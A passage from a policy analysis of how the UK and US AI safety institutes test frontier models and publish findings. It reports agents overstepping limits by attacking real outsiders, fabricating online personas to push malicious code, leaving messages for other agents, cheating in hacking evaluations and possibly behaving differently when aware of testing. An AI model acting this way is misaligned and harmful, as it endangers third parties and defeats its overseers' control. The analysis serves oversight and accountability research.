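Other agencies also deal with incidents of this kind. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which is responsible for national cybersecurity, commented publicly on an earlier case in which OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. It named one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol.

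The episode shows that a junior partner's government will criticise an American developer in public. But Australia was the injured party, and Albanese was condemning an intrusion that OpenAI did not dispute. An institute that publishes a previously unnoticed flaw must defend its own evidence, which it may have obtained through access that the company can withdraw.

### Access, capacity or withholding

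Lack of access would explain much of why smaller institutes have published so little, since an institute that has never received an unreleased model has no findings about it to withhold. But they would publish just as little if they were hiding flaws they had found, so evidence of what each institute was able to test is more useful.

For some members, that evidence points to limited capacity. Kenya has no documented computing power for evaluation. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) records that Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations for the second joint exercise. Australia also commissioned its institute's first report from one of the five. France's institute wrote its July post about scarce resources. A small team may also do more good by checking how models behave in its own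 language, which few others will do, than by repeating tests that Britain can run on a larger scale.

Limited capacity is a weaker explanation for South Korea. Its institute ran seven models in the third exercise, including the closed Model A, and measured how safely each one behaved. It therefore had results on specific companies' products, but the published report withholds the companies' names. A format agreed for the whole exercise could explain the omission, and nothing suggests that a developer or the United States requested it.

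But the labels were still in place when Seah and colleagues released their paper in January 2026, six months after the institutes first published the results. Developers have since replaced most models of that generation. Naming the models now would do the companies little harm and would let outsiders check the results, including which of the two hacking models was sensitive to temperature.

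## British and American agreements, joint evaluations and limits on publication

Britain and the United States test AI models together, both bilaterally and through the Network. AISI also has agreements with Australia, Germany and several American companies. Any rule that requires or forbids an institute to publish an adverse finding would most likely be in these agreements. But their public descriptions mostly concern how the parties share results with each other, and give few details about publication.

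### Agreements between governments

The British and American institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* says they agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research insights and access to models, and exchange expert staff. The two governments said at the time that they intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. In British practice, a memorandum of understanding records political intentions and creates no legal duties, so neither institute could sue the other for withholding a result.

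The memorandum allows the two institutes to share results, but the governments announced no procedure for publishing them, including who would review a draft, what either side could remove, or what would happen if one institute wanted to publish and the other objected. According to the British government's summary, the exchange of information is also subject to each country's laws and contracts. AISI might therefore be unable to share its findings with the Americans if it had promised a developer confidentiality.

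AISI signed an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute in May 2026, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement in June. AISI says the Australian agreement is to collaborate on best practices in evaluation and share research findings. "Research findings" could mean a paper on methods or the results of a test on an unreleased model. The joint statement is broader, and commits Britain and Germany to work together so that developers build advanced AI safely and governments understand its risks. AISI's summaries of the two documents don't mention review before publication, redaction or legal force.

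AISI's summary of the American agreement includes sharing access to models, but its summary of the Australian one does not. If Australia receives findings without access to the models tested, it can't rerun the tests and will depend on Britain for information much as Britain depends on the United States for models.

### Agreements with developers

AISI collaborates voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has also had a research memorandum with Google DeepMind since December 2025 and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. NIST announced that the institute would give the companies safety feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart, so the companies knew that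 both governments would be involved.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, describes CAISI's testing agreements as voluntary too. It adds that governments and outside evaluators discuss their methods with others but do not always share the methods themselves.

A voluntary agreement can still contain binding duties. A company may be free to withhold its next model from an institute, while the institute remains legally bound to keep secret what it learned from the last one. Neither AISI nor CAISI has published the full terms of its agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether they work this way, whether a company sees a report before publication, or how long it has to respond. If a report is missing, outsiders also can't tell whether the institute chose not to publish it or had agreed not to.

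Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what reaches the public and how people interpret the results. They work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they have an interest in the matter. Their description also fits private evaluators better than AISI, which has its own public budget. But AISI still needs companies to give it early access, and it sometimes does research with them, including a 2025 study with Anthropic on how attackers can corrupt a model's training data.

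### What embedded assessors may publish

Private evaluators have disclosed more about their terms than the institutes have, and those terms show what a host lab will accept. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to bring outside evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began first, and a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, now has such access and will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026).

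The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can require narrow redactions, which *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) says cover certain sensitive findings. Anthropic explains that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

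Anthropic compares the METR team to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. But bank examiners have a legal right to be there, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. A law could change this, and Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include giving it time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. Responsible disclosure may justify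 a delay while engineers repair a flaw, but a finding loses much of its value to users if it is published only after OpenAI has replaced the model.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research has six staff at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

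NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

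Apollo soon used its right to describe the limits on its evaluation. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. A company that restricts access this way does not need to censor a report, because the evaluator never obtains the adverse finding. Apollo's complaint at least lets readers know why the final report may be inconclusive.

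METR has gone further and publicly disputed a host lab's wording. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

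The numerical difference is tiny, and Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate. METR objected to the impression the statement left. This is a good example of an evaluator contradicting a host lab it depends on, because METR published even though it needed Anthropic's cooperation for later work. But readers had to take much of METR's judgement on trust, because the published version left out most of the evidence.

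An evaluator can reduce this problem by assessing the redactions. METR (2026) did so in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR read the unredacted report, then assessed the general nature and scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Readers could then learn whether an informed outsider thought the omissions were fair.

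METR has also defended a company's right to review its work. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that the published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered such a review reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight. Government institutes could publish a similar list of what their reports leave out.

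### How classification could hide a disagreement

Governments can impose a kind of secrecy that companies cannot. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, American officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if it falls into a listed category and its disclosure could be expected to damage national security. The categories include scientific and technological matters related to national security, and information that a foreign government supplied in confidence. American law also treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment it exists. This rule could cover a model's answers when evaluators test its knowledge of nuclear weapons.

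Suppose AISI and CAISI run ten tests on a model. They agree on the results of seven unclassified tests of ordinary hacking skills, but disagree on the results of three classified tests that involve attacks on military systems. A public report on only the seven would accurately show complete agreement. Readers would not learn of the disagreement, and might not learn that the other three tests took place.

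If AISI wrote a rebuttal that quoted a classified American result, the rebuttal would have to carry the same protection as the result. Under the control principle, AISI would also need American consent to release that result. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials to make damaging disclosures of information that another state has supplied in confidence. A British official who thought an American assessment was wrong could tell ministers so privately, but might be unable to explain why in public.

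The American order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal error or prevent embarrassment. This protects against the most blatant abuse, but outsiders can rarely check whether officials have complied, because the relevant material is secret. No public evidence shows that either government has classified a disagreement over an AI test.

The rules for American testing are also not public. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, in The Information, reported that the administration had declined to disclose details. So the public can't tell whether the framework allows CAISI to share results with foreign institutes, or who decides what to publish.

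### Two joint reports from late 2024

The British and American institutes published two joint evaluations of American models under the Biden administration. The first, on 19 November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second, on 18 December, covered OpenAI's o1. The institutes tested both models before launch, when the companies could still act on the findings, but published the reports four weeks after launch for Claude and about two weeks after for o1.

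The institutes tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. They ran separate but complementary tests and attributed each result to the institute that obtained it, so readers could see what each had done and where their results supported different conclusions.

The American and British institutes got different results when they compared o1's hacking skills with those of other models. The American institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, some public and some its own. At the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%.

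The institutes did not present this as a dispute, and they did not need to, because the British percentages covered one level of difficulty while the American ones covered a whole set of different challenges. A model can do better on one set and worse on another. But the format allowed the conflicting results to appear side by side without either institute having to concede.

The report on Claude also contained bad news for a host lab, since both institutes found they could often get around the model's built-in safeguards. They added that this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models. Britain took little diplomatic risk by publishing this result because the American institute had found the same thing.

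### One voice on Kimi K3

The institutes published another joint evaluation in July 2026, this time combining their findings. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) attributes every result to "UK AISI / CAISI". The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July.

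They used two main tests. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model receives a flawed version of the engine and must turn the flaw into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on hacking as of June. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over a target. K3 never reached it, and The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2 did not either. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

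The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders, so the one success shows only that K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems once someone directs it and gives it initial access.

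K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards off to measure their maximum ability, so the scores are not a comparison of how well the companies prevent misuse.

UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge that the assessment is preliminary. They could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. They do not attribute results or judgements to either institute. The network attack comes from AISI's own set of tests, and the method for combining scores comes from CAISI's earlier reports, so a well-informed reader can guess how they divided the work. If the two teams disagreed about how dangerous K3 was, the joint text does not show it.

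A joint publication can obscure why a score changed. On 8 July, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment gives 24% for the same model on the same 41 tasks. UK AISI and CAISI do not explain the difference, which could come from new runs, different settings or pooled results. They also updated the page on 12 August without saying what they had changed. In the Network's 2024 pilot, by contrast, the institutes published Singapore's old and new mathematics scores and the reason for the revision.

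K3 was easy for the institutes to agree on. Moonshot could not threaten either institute's access to American models, and the main conclusion, that a Chinese model trailed American ones, suited Washington. The assessment is good evidence that the institutes can work together quickly, but little evidence of whether Britain would dissent.

### What each institute publishes alone

AISI's separate publications provide a better test, because several criticise American models by name. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack involves tampering with software that other people rely on. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the same kind of attack during its testing. In November 2025 it had published findings on the alignment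 of three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

The Astra result is stronger evidence of independence than AISI's July report on agents from two rival companies, because it singles out one host lab and its new flagship model. AISI published the Astra result the same month the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the institute. The result doesn't show whether OpenAI reviewed the report before publication.

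CAISI has a different mandate. NIST says President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models. Its published assessments of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM use American models mainly for comparison. The two institutes therefore seldom publish separate full assessments of the same American model, which makes an open clash between them less likely. Chinese open-weight models offer the best comparison of their judgements, because both institutes have tested them.

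### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Both institutes have estimated how far the best open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones. The gap gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can download a model with similar skills and remove its safeguards. AISI estimates a gap of four to seven months in hacking. CAISI's best-known estimate is about eight months, for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. At first sight, AISI, the junior partner, seems to estimate a smaller lead for American companies than the American government does.

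In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the British estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI finds a closed model that performed about as well as the open-weight one and counts the months between their releases. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for people with little security knowledge to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released in February, a gap of four months. In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it.

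DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a gap of five months. But on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI's result on that test therefore implies a gap of more than seven months, which is outside its headline range. AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

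CAISI uses a statistical method developed for school examinations. CAISI (2026) gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales the abilities so that an advantage of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

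DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI draws trend lines through the scores of the leading American and Chinese models and measures the gap between them in months. It found that DeepSeek performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

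But this estimate gives equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Only a fifth of it concerns what AISI measured. CAISI used only one hacking test, and it estimated DeepSeek's score on that test from a subset of the tasks.

GLM-5.2 allows a closer comparison, since both institutes tested its hacking skills and published in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates those skills level with Opus 4.6's, and AISI chose the same model as the match on its short tasks. Opus 4.6 was released four months before GLM-5.2, so the gap is four months in both cases. Across all the subjects it tested, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of six months.

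| Institute | Open-weight model | What it tested | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months, from release dates |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months, from release dates |
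| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI has not published a figure in months for either Kimi model's gap, either alone or in the joint assessment of K3. It found in December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, was still below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks. Opus 4 was more than five months older than Kimi K2 Thinking, so the gap was also more than five months, which is compatible with the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI had planned to measure K3's gap in the same way as GLM-5.2's once K3's weights were public, but by late October its list of posts showed no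 separate result.

The institutes tested different skills and models, so the difference between "four to seven" and "about eight" is not evidence that they disagree. Where both measured GLM-5.2's hacking skills, their results agreed. Their agreement on DeepSeek is less certain, because CAISI did not publish a separate gap for DeepSeek's hacking skills. The GLM-5.2 results are also not fully independent, because CAISI ran ExploitBench with Inspect, a testing framework that AISI built. A fault in Inspect could affect both institutes' results.

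Other estimates fall in a similar range. In June 2026, before the release of GLM-5.2, the AISI official Andrew Strait put the gap at perhaps five to seven months (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). The research organisation Epoch AI later used its own index and a newer model, GLM-5.3, and put the gap at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

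All these figures give the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has just matched, which may differ from the time open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model from April 2026. AISI cautions that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made.

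The clearest contradiction in these evaluations is between CAISI's results and the Chinese developers' own. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI's put it level with one about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on those. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software engineering test. Both models are open-weight, so neither company could punish CAISI by withdrawing access.

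## Britain's loss of access to American models in 2026

AISI has more access to lose when testing unreleased American models than CAISI has when testing Chinese open-weight ones. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. Four weeks earlier, AISI had reported that the previous version, Mythos 5, tried to deceive real people during a test. The White House also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them.

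The evidence for retaliation is mixed. The order of these events suggests it, but the United States had already restricted foreign users in June, before AISI's report, and it reversed its request in October, less than two weeks after AISI published another adverse finding.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access | AISI publication |
|---|---|---|
| April | | Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | US export controls cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | |
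| 1 July | Anthropic restores both models | |
| 4 August | | Report on 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test | |
| 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency starts testing Mythos 5 | |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | |
| 28 September | | Finding on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports the reversal | |
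| 23 October | | Analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour |
| 1 December | | Hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Export controls in June

In April, AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its unusual hacking skills. It was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack later used in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The result supported Anthropic's account of the model's skills.

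Anthropic released the next versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June, after AISI had tested both. Three days later the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, reports that Anthropic had to withdraw the two models and restored them on 1 July.

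American export law may explain why an order about foreigners led to a complete withdrawal. It generally treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A company that can't check each user's nationality may have to shut out Americans too. If the June order followed this rule, it covered a British tester in AISI's San Francisco office as well as one in London.

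It is unclear whether AISI lost access during those 19 days or received an exemption, but it was running Mythos 5 by 25 July. Either way, the order weakened AISI's position, because it showed that Washington could cut off foreign testers regardless of what the company wanted. The order also came from the department that houses CAISI, AISI's closest foreign partner.

### The incident AISI disclosed in August

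On 4 August AISI published the full account of its July incident. The *Incident Report* describes a test that compared a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an older one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people online to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

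The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and reused what it had left. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence of how the model usually behaves than nine unconnected incidents would be.

AISI also took some of the blame. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full capabilities, but it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

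AISI conceded that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models improved. It found no evidence of real-world harm, and could not tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. It also warned that the agent had failed only narrowly in several cases, because people had stopped it and no technical barrier would have.

The report was unwelcome to Anthropic and embarrassing for AISI, which makes it fairly good evidence of candour. But AISI would have struggled to keep the incident quiet, because the maintainer had challenged the code in public, a member of the public had examined it, and AISI had to tell GitHub, which hosted the project. An institute can much more easily withhold a flaw that only its own staff have seen.

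Anthropic had already reported similar problems before AISI's report. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests, and it later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had given them one. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

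### Mythos 5.1 without AISI

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around Mythos Preview. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received the model. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. In its launch announcement, it described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners.

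The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office told the trade publication ITPro that AISI still worked closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about the Financial Times report in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Albanese was far harsher about OpenAI the same month, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Australian government websites, while Britain had only lost access that had been given voluntarily and that it hoped to get back.

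British officials were more worried than these statements suggest. They told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get Mythos 5.1 either. It began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks, whereas AISI had tested that model before its launch in June. The European Commission's legal power to request models for evaluation apparently did not get ENISA access any faster than Britain's voluntary arrangement had given AISI.

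Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy institute in London, called the exclusion "just the start of what is to come". He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent". He said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI and, if so, an American review can't fully replace a British one.

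Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system. He wrote that an institute that depends on companies offering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Parliament could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but that might not have helped in this case because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. Such a law would have most force over products that companies want to sell to British customers, and the most dangerous models may stay out of that market for months.

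### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September, two days after Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations, Politico reported the White House request. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to review new models and make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

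The official reason is plausible, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful to whoever gets it first, and a government might sensibly fix its own systems before more people can use the model. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra doesn't contradict the stated policy, because the US government was also among that model's first testers. But the administration has not published its testing framework, despite a joint request from prominent organisations on the left and right, so outsiders can't check whether the rule existed before September or how long a review may take.

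On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, describes the change as a softer stance on international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had told developers they must report security incidents involving their models. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented on the reversal, and the report gave no reason for it. The reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

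American companies could again share their models early, and could still decline.

### What AISI published while its access was in doubt

UK AISI published little in the first weeks. Its blog carried one post between 4 August and 28 September, about a tool for saving computing power in tests, compared with at least six in July. The drop could reflect caution, but it could also be because AISI had disabled its staff's access to its most capable models on 28 July and was rebuilding its security, or because British public bodies often publish less in August.

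The next post came four days after Politico reported the White House request, and it criticised OpenAI. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI had tested whether the model would attack outsiders when asked only to complete a hacking exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the network and the people in it, so no action reached a real system. The testers switched off the filters that would normally block such behaviour.

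Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of AISI's simulations. Astra created fake identities and submitted malicious code to simulated software projects, much as Mythos 5 had done on the real internet. AISI found a higher rate for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

This finding was fully adverse because it seemed to conflict with the host lab's own account. In its safety overview of the model, OpenAI wrote that its alignment evaluations showed Astra to be less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two results could both be correct, since OpenAI was summarising many kinds of test, while AISI measured one kind of misconduct with the filters off. But a reader who had seen only OpenAI's statement would have expected the opposite result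 from AISI.

Publishing the finding may have been less brave than its timing makes it look. AISI already had its results, so nobody could stop it from publishing them by withholding the model. The White House had already asked companies to stop sharing new models, so AISI had less immediate access to lose. It did risk prolonging the restriction. It also waited until about three weeks after Astra's release, too late for customers deciding whether to adopt the model at launch.

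In October, AISI published two general posts, one on the security of its test systems and one on good technical practice for AI developers. On 23 October it published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the July test as a simulation to find out whether the model had attacked people because it thought they were fictional. A genuine mistake would be less worrying than an attack on people it knew were real.

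Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly about the scope of the test, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief therefore can't be the whole explanation. The finding also makes it harder to dismiss the Astra result by arguing that the model might have guessed that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

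They also report similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. This matters for safety and also makes the report easier for Anthropic to accept.

Anthropic published a parallel study the same day, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In it, Anthropic examines all nine runs in which Mythos 5 misbehaved and accepts that the model's actions affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both studies found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

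The disagreement matters in practice because the newer models should behave better in ordinary use if training improved them, but might not if they merely recognised the test. Two institutions with access to the same transcripts published different interpretations on the same day, so readers could compare them, which the joint assessment of Kimi K3 did not allow. But the parties must have agreed on a date, and the public does not know whether either changed its text after seeing the other's.

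In October AISI again had access that it could lose, so that month is a better test of its independence than September. But publishing an analysis that the host lab had agreed to accompany was easier than publishing one the lab opposed.

### Retaliation, American policy or Anthropic's choice

Retaliation would mean that someone in Washington or at Anthropic restricted AISI's access because of what it had published. The best evidence for this is that Anthropic withheld its next model from AISI, while OpenAI let AISI test its next model before release. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken nearly all the actions in the August report, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two.

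The order of events adds less than it seems to, because AISI criticises American models so often. It published unwelcome results in July, August, September and October, including a July finding that models had cheated in all its hacking evaluations. A restriction at almost any time that summer or autumn would have followed one of these results closely. Bayes' rule makes the point more exact. The odds of retaliation after seeing a restriction closely follow a finding are the odds beforehand multiplied by

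*r* = P(sequence | retaliation) / P(sequence | no retaliation).

Suppose the probability of retaliation was 10% before anyone considered the timing, and that retaliation would certainly have produced this sequence. If a restriction imposed for other reasons had a 50% chance of following a critical report within a month, *r* is 2 and the probability of retaliation rises to 18%. If AISI had criticised a company only once that year, the chance of coincidence might be one in twelve, which would make *r* 12 and raise the probability to 57%. These figures are invented, but they show why retaliation is harder to detect against an institute that criticises often.

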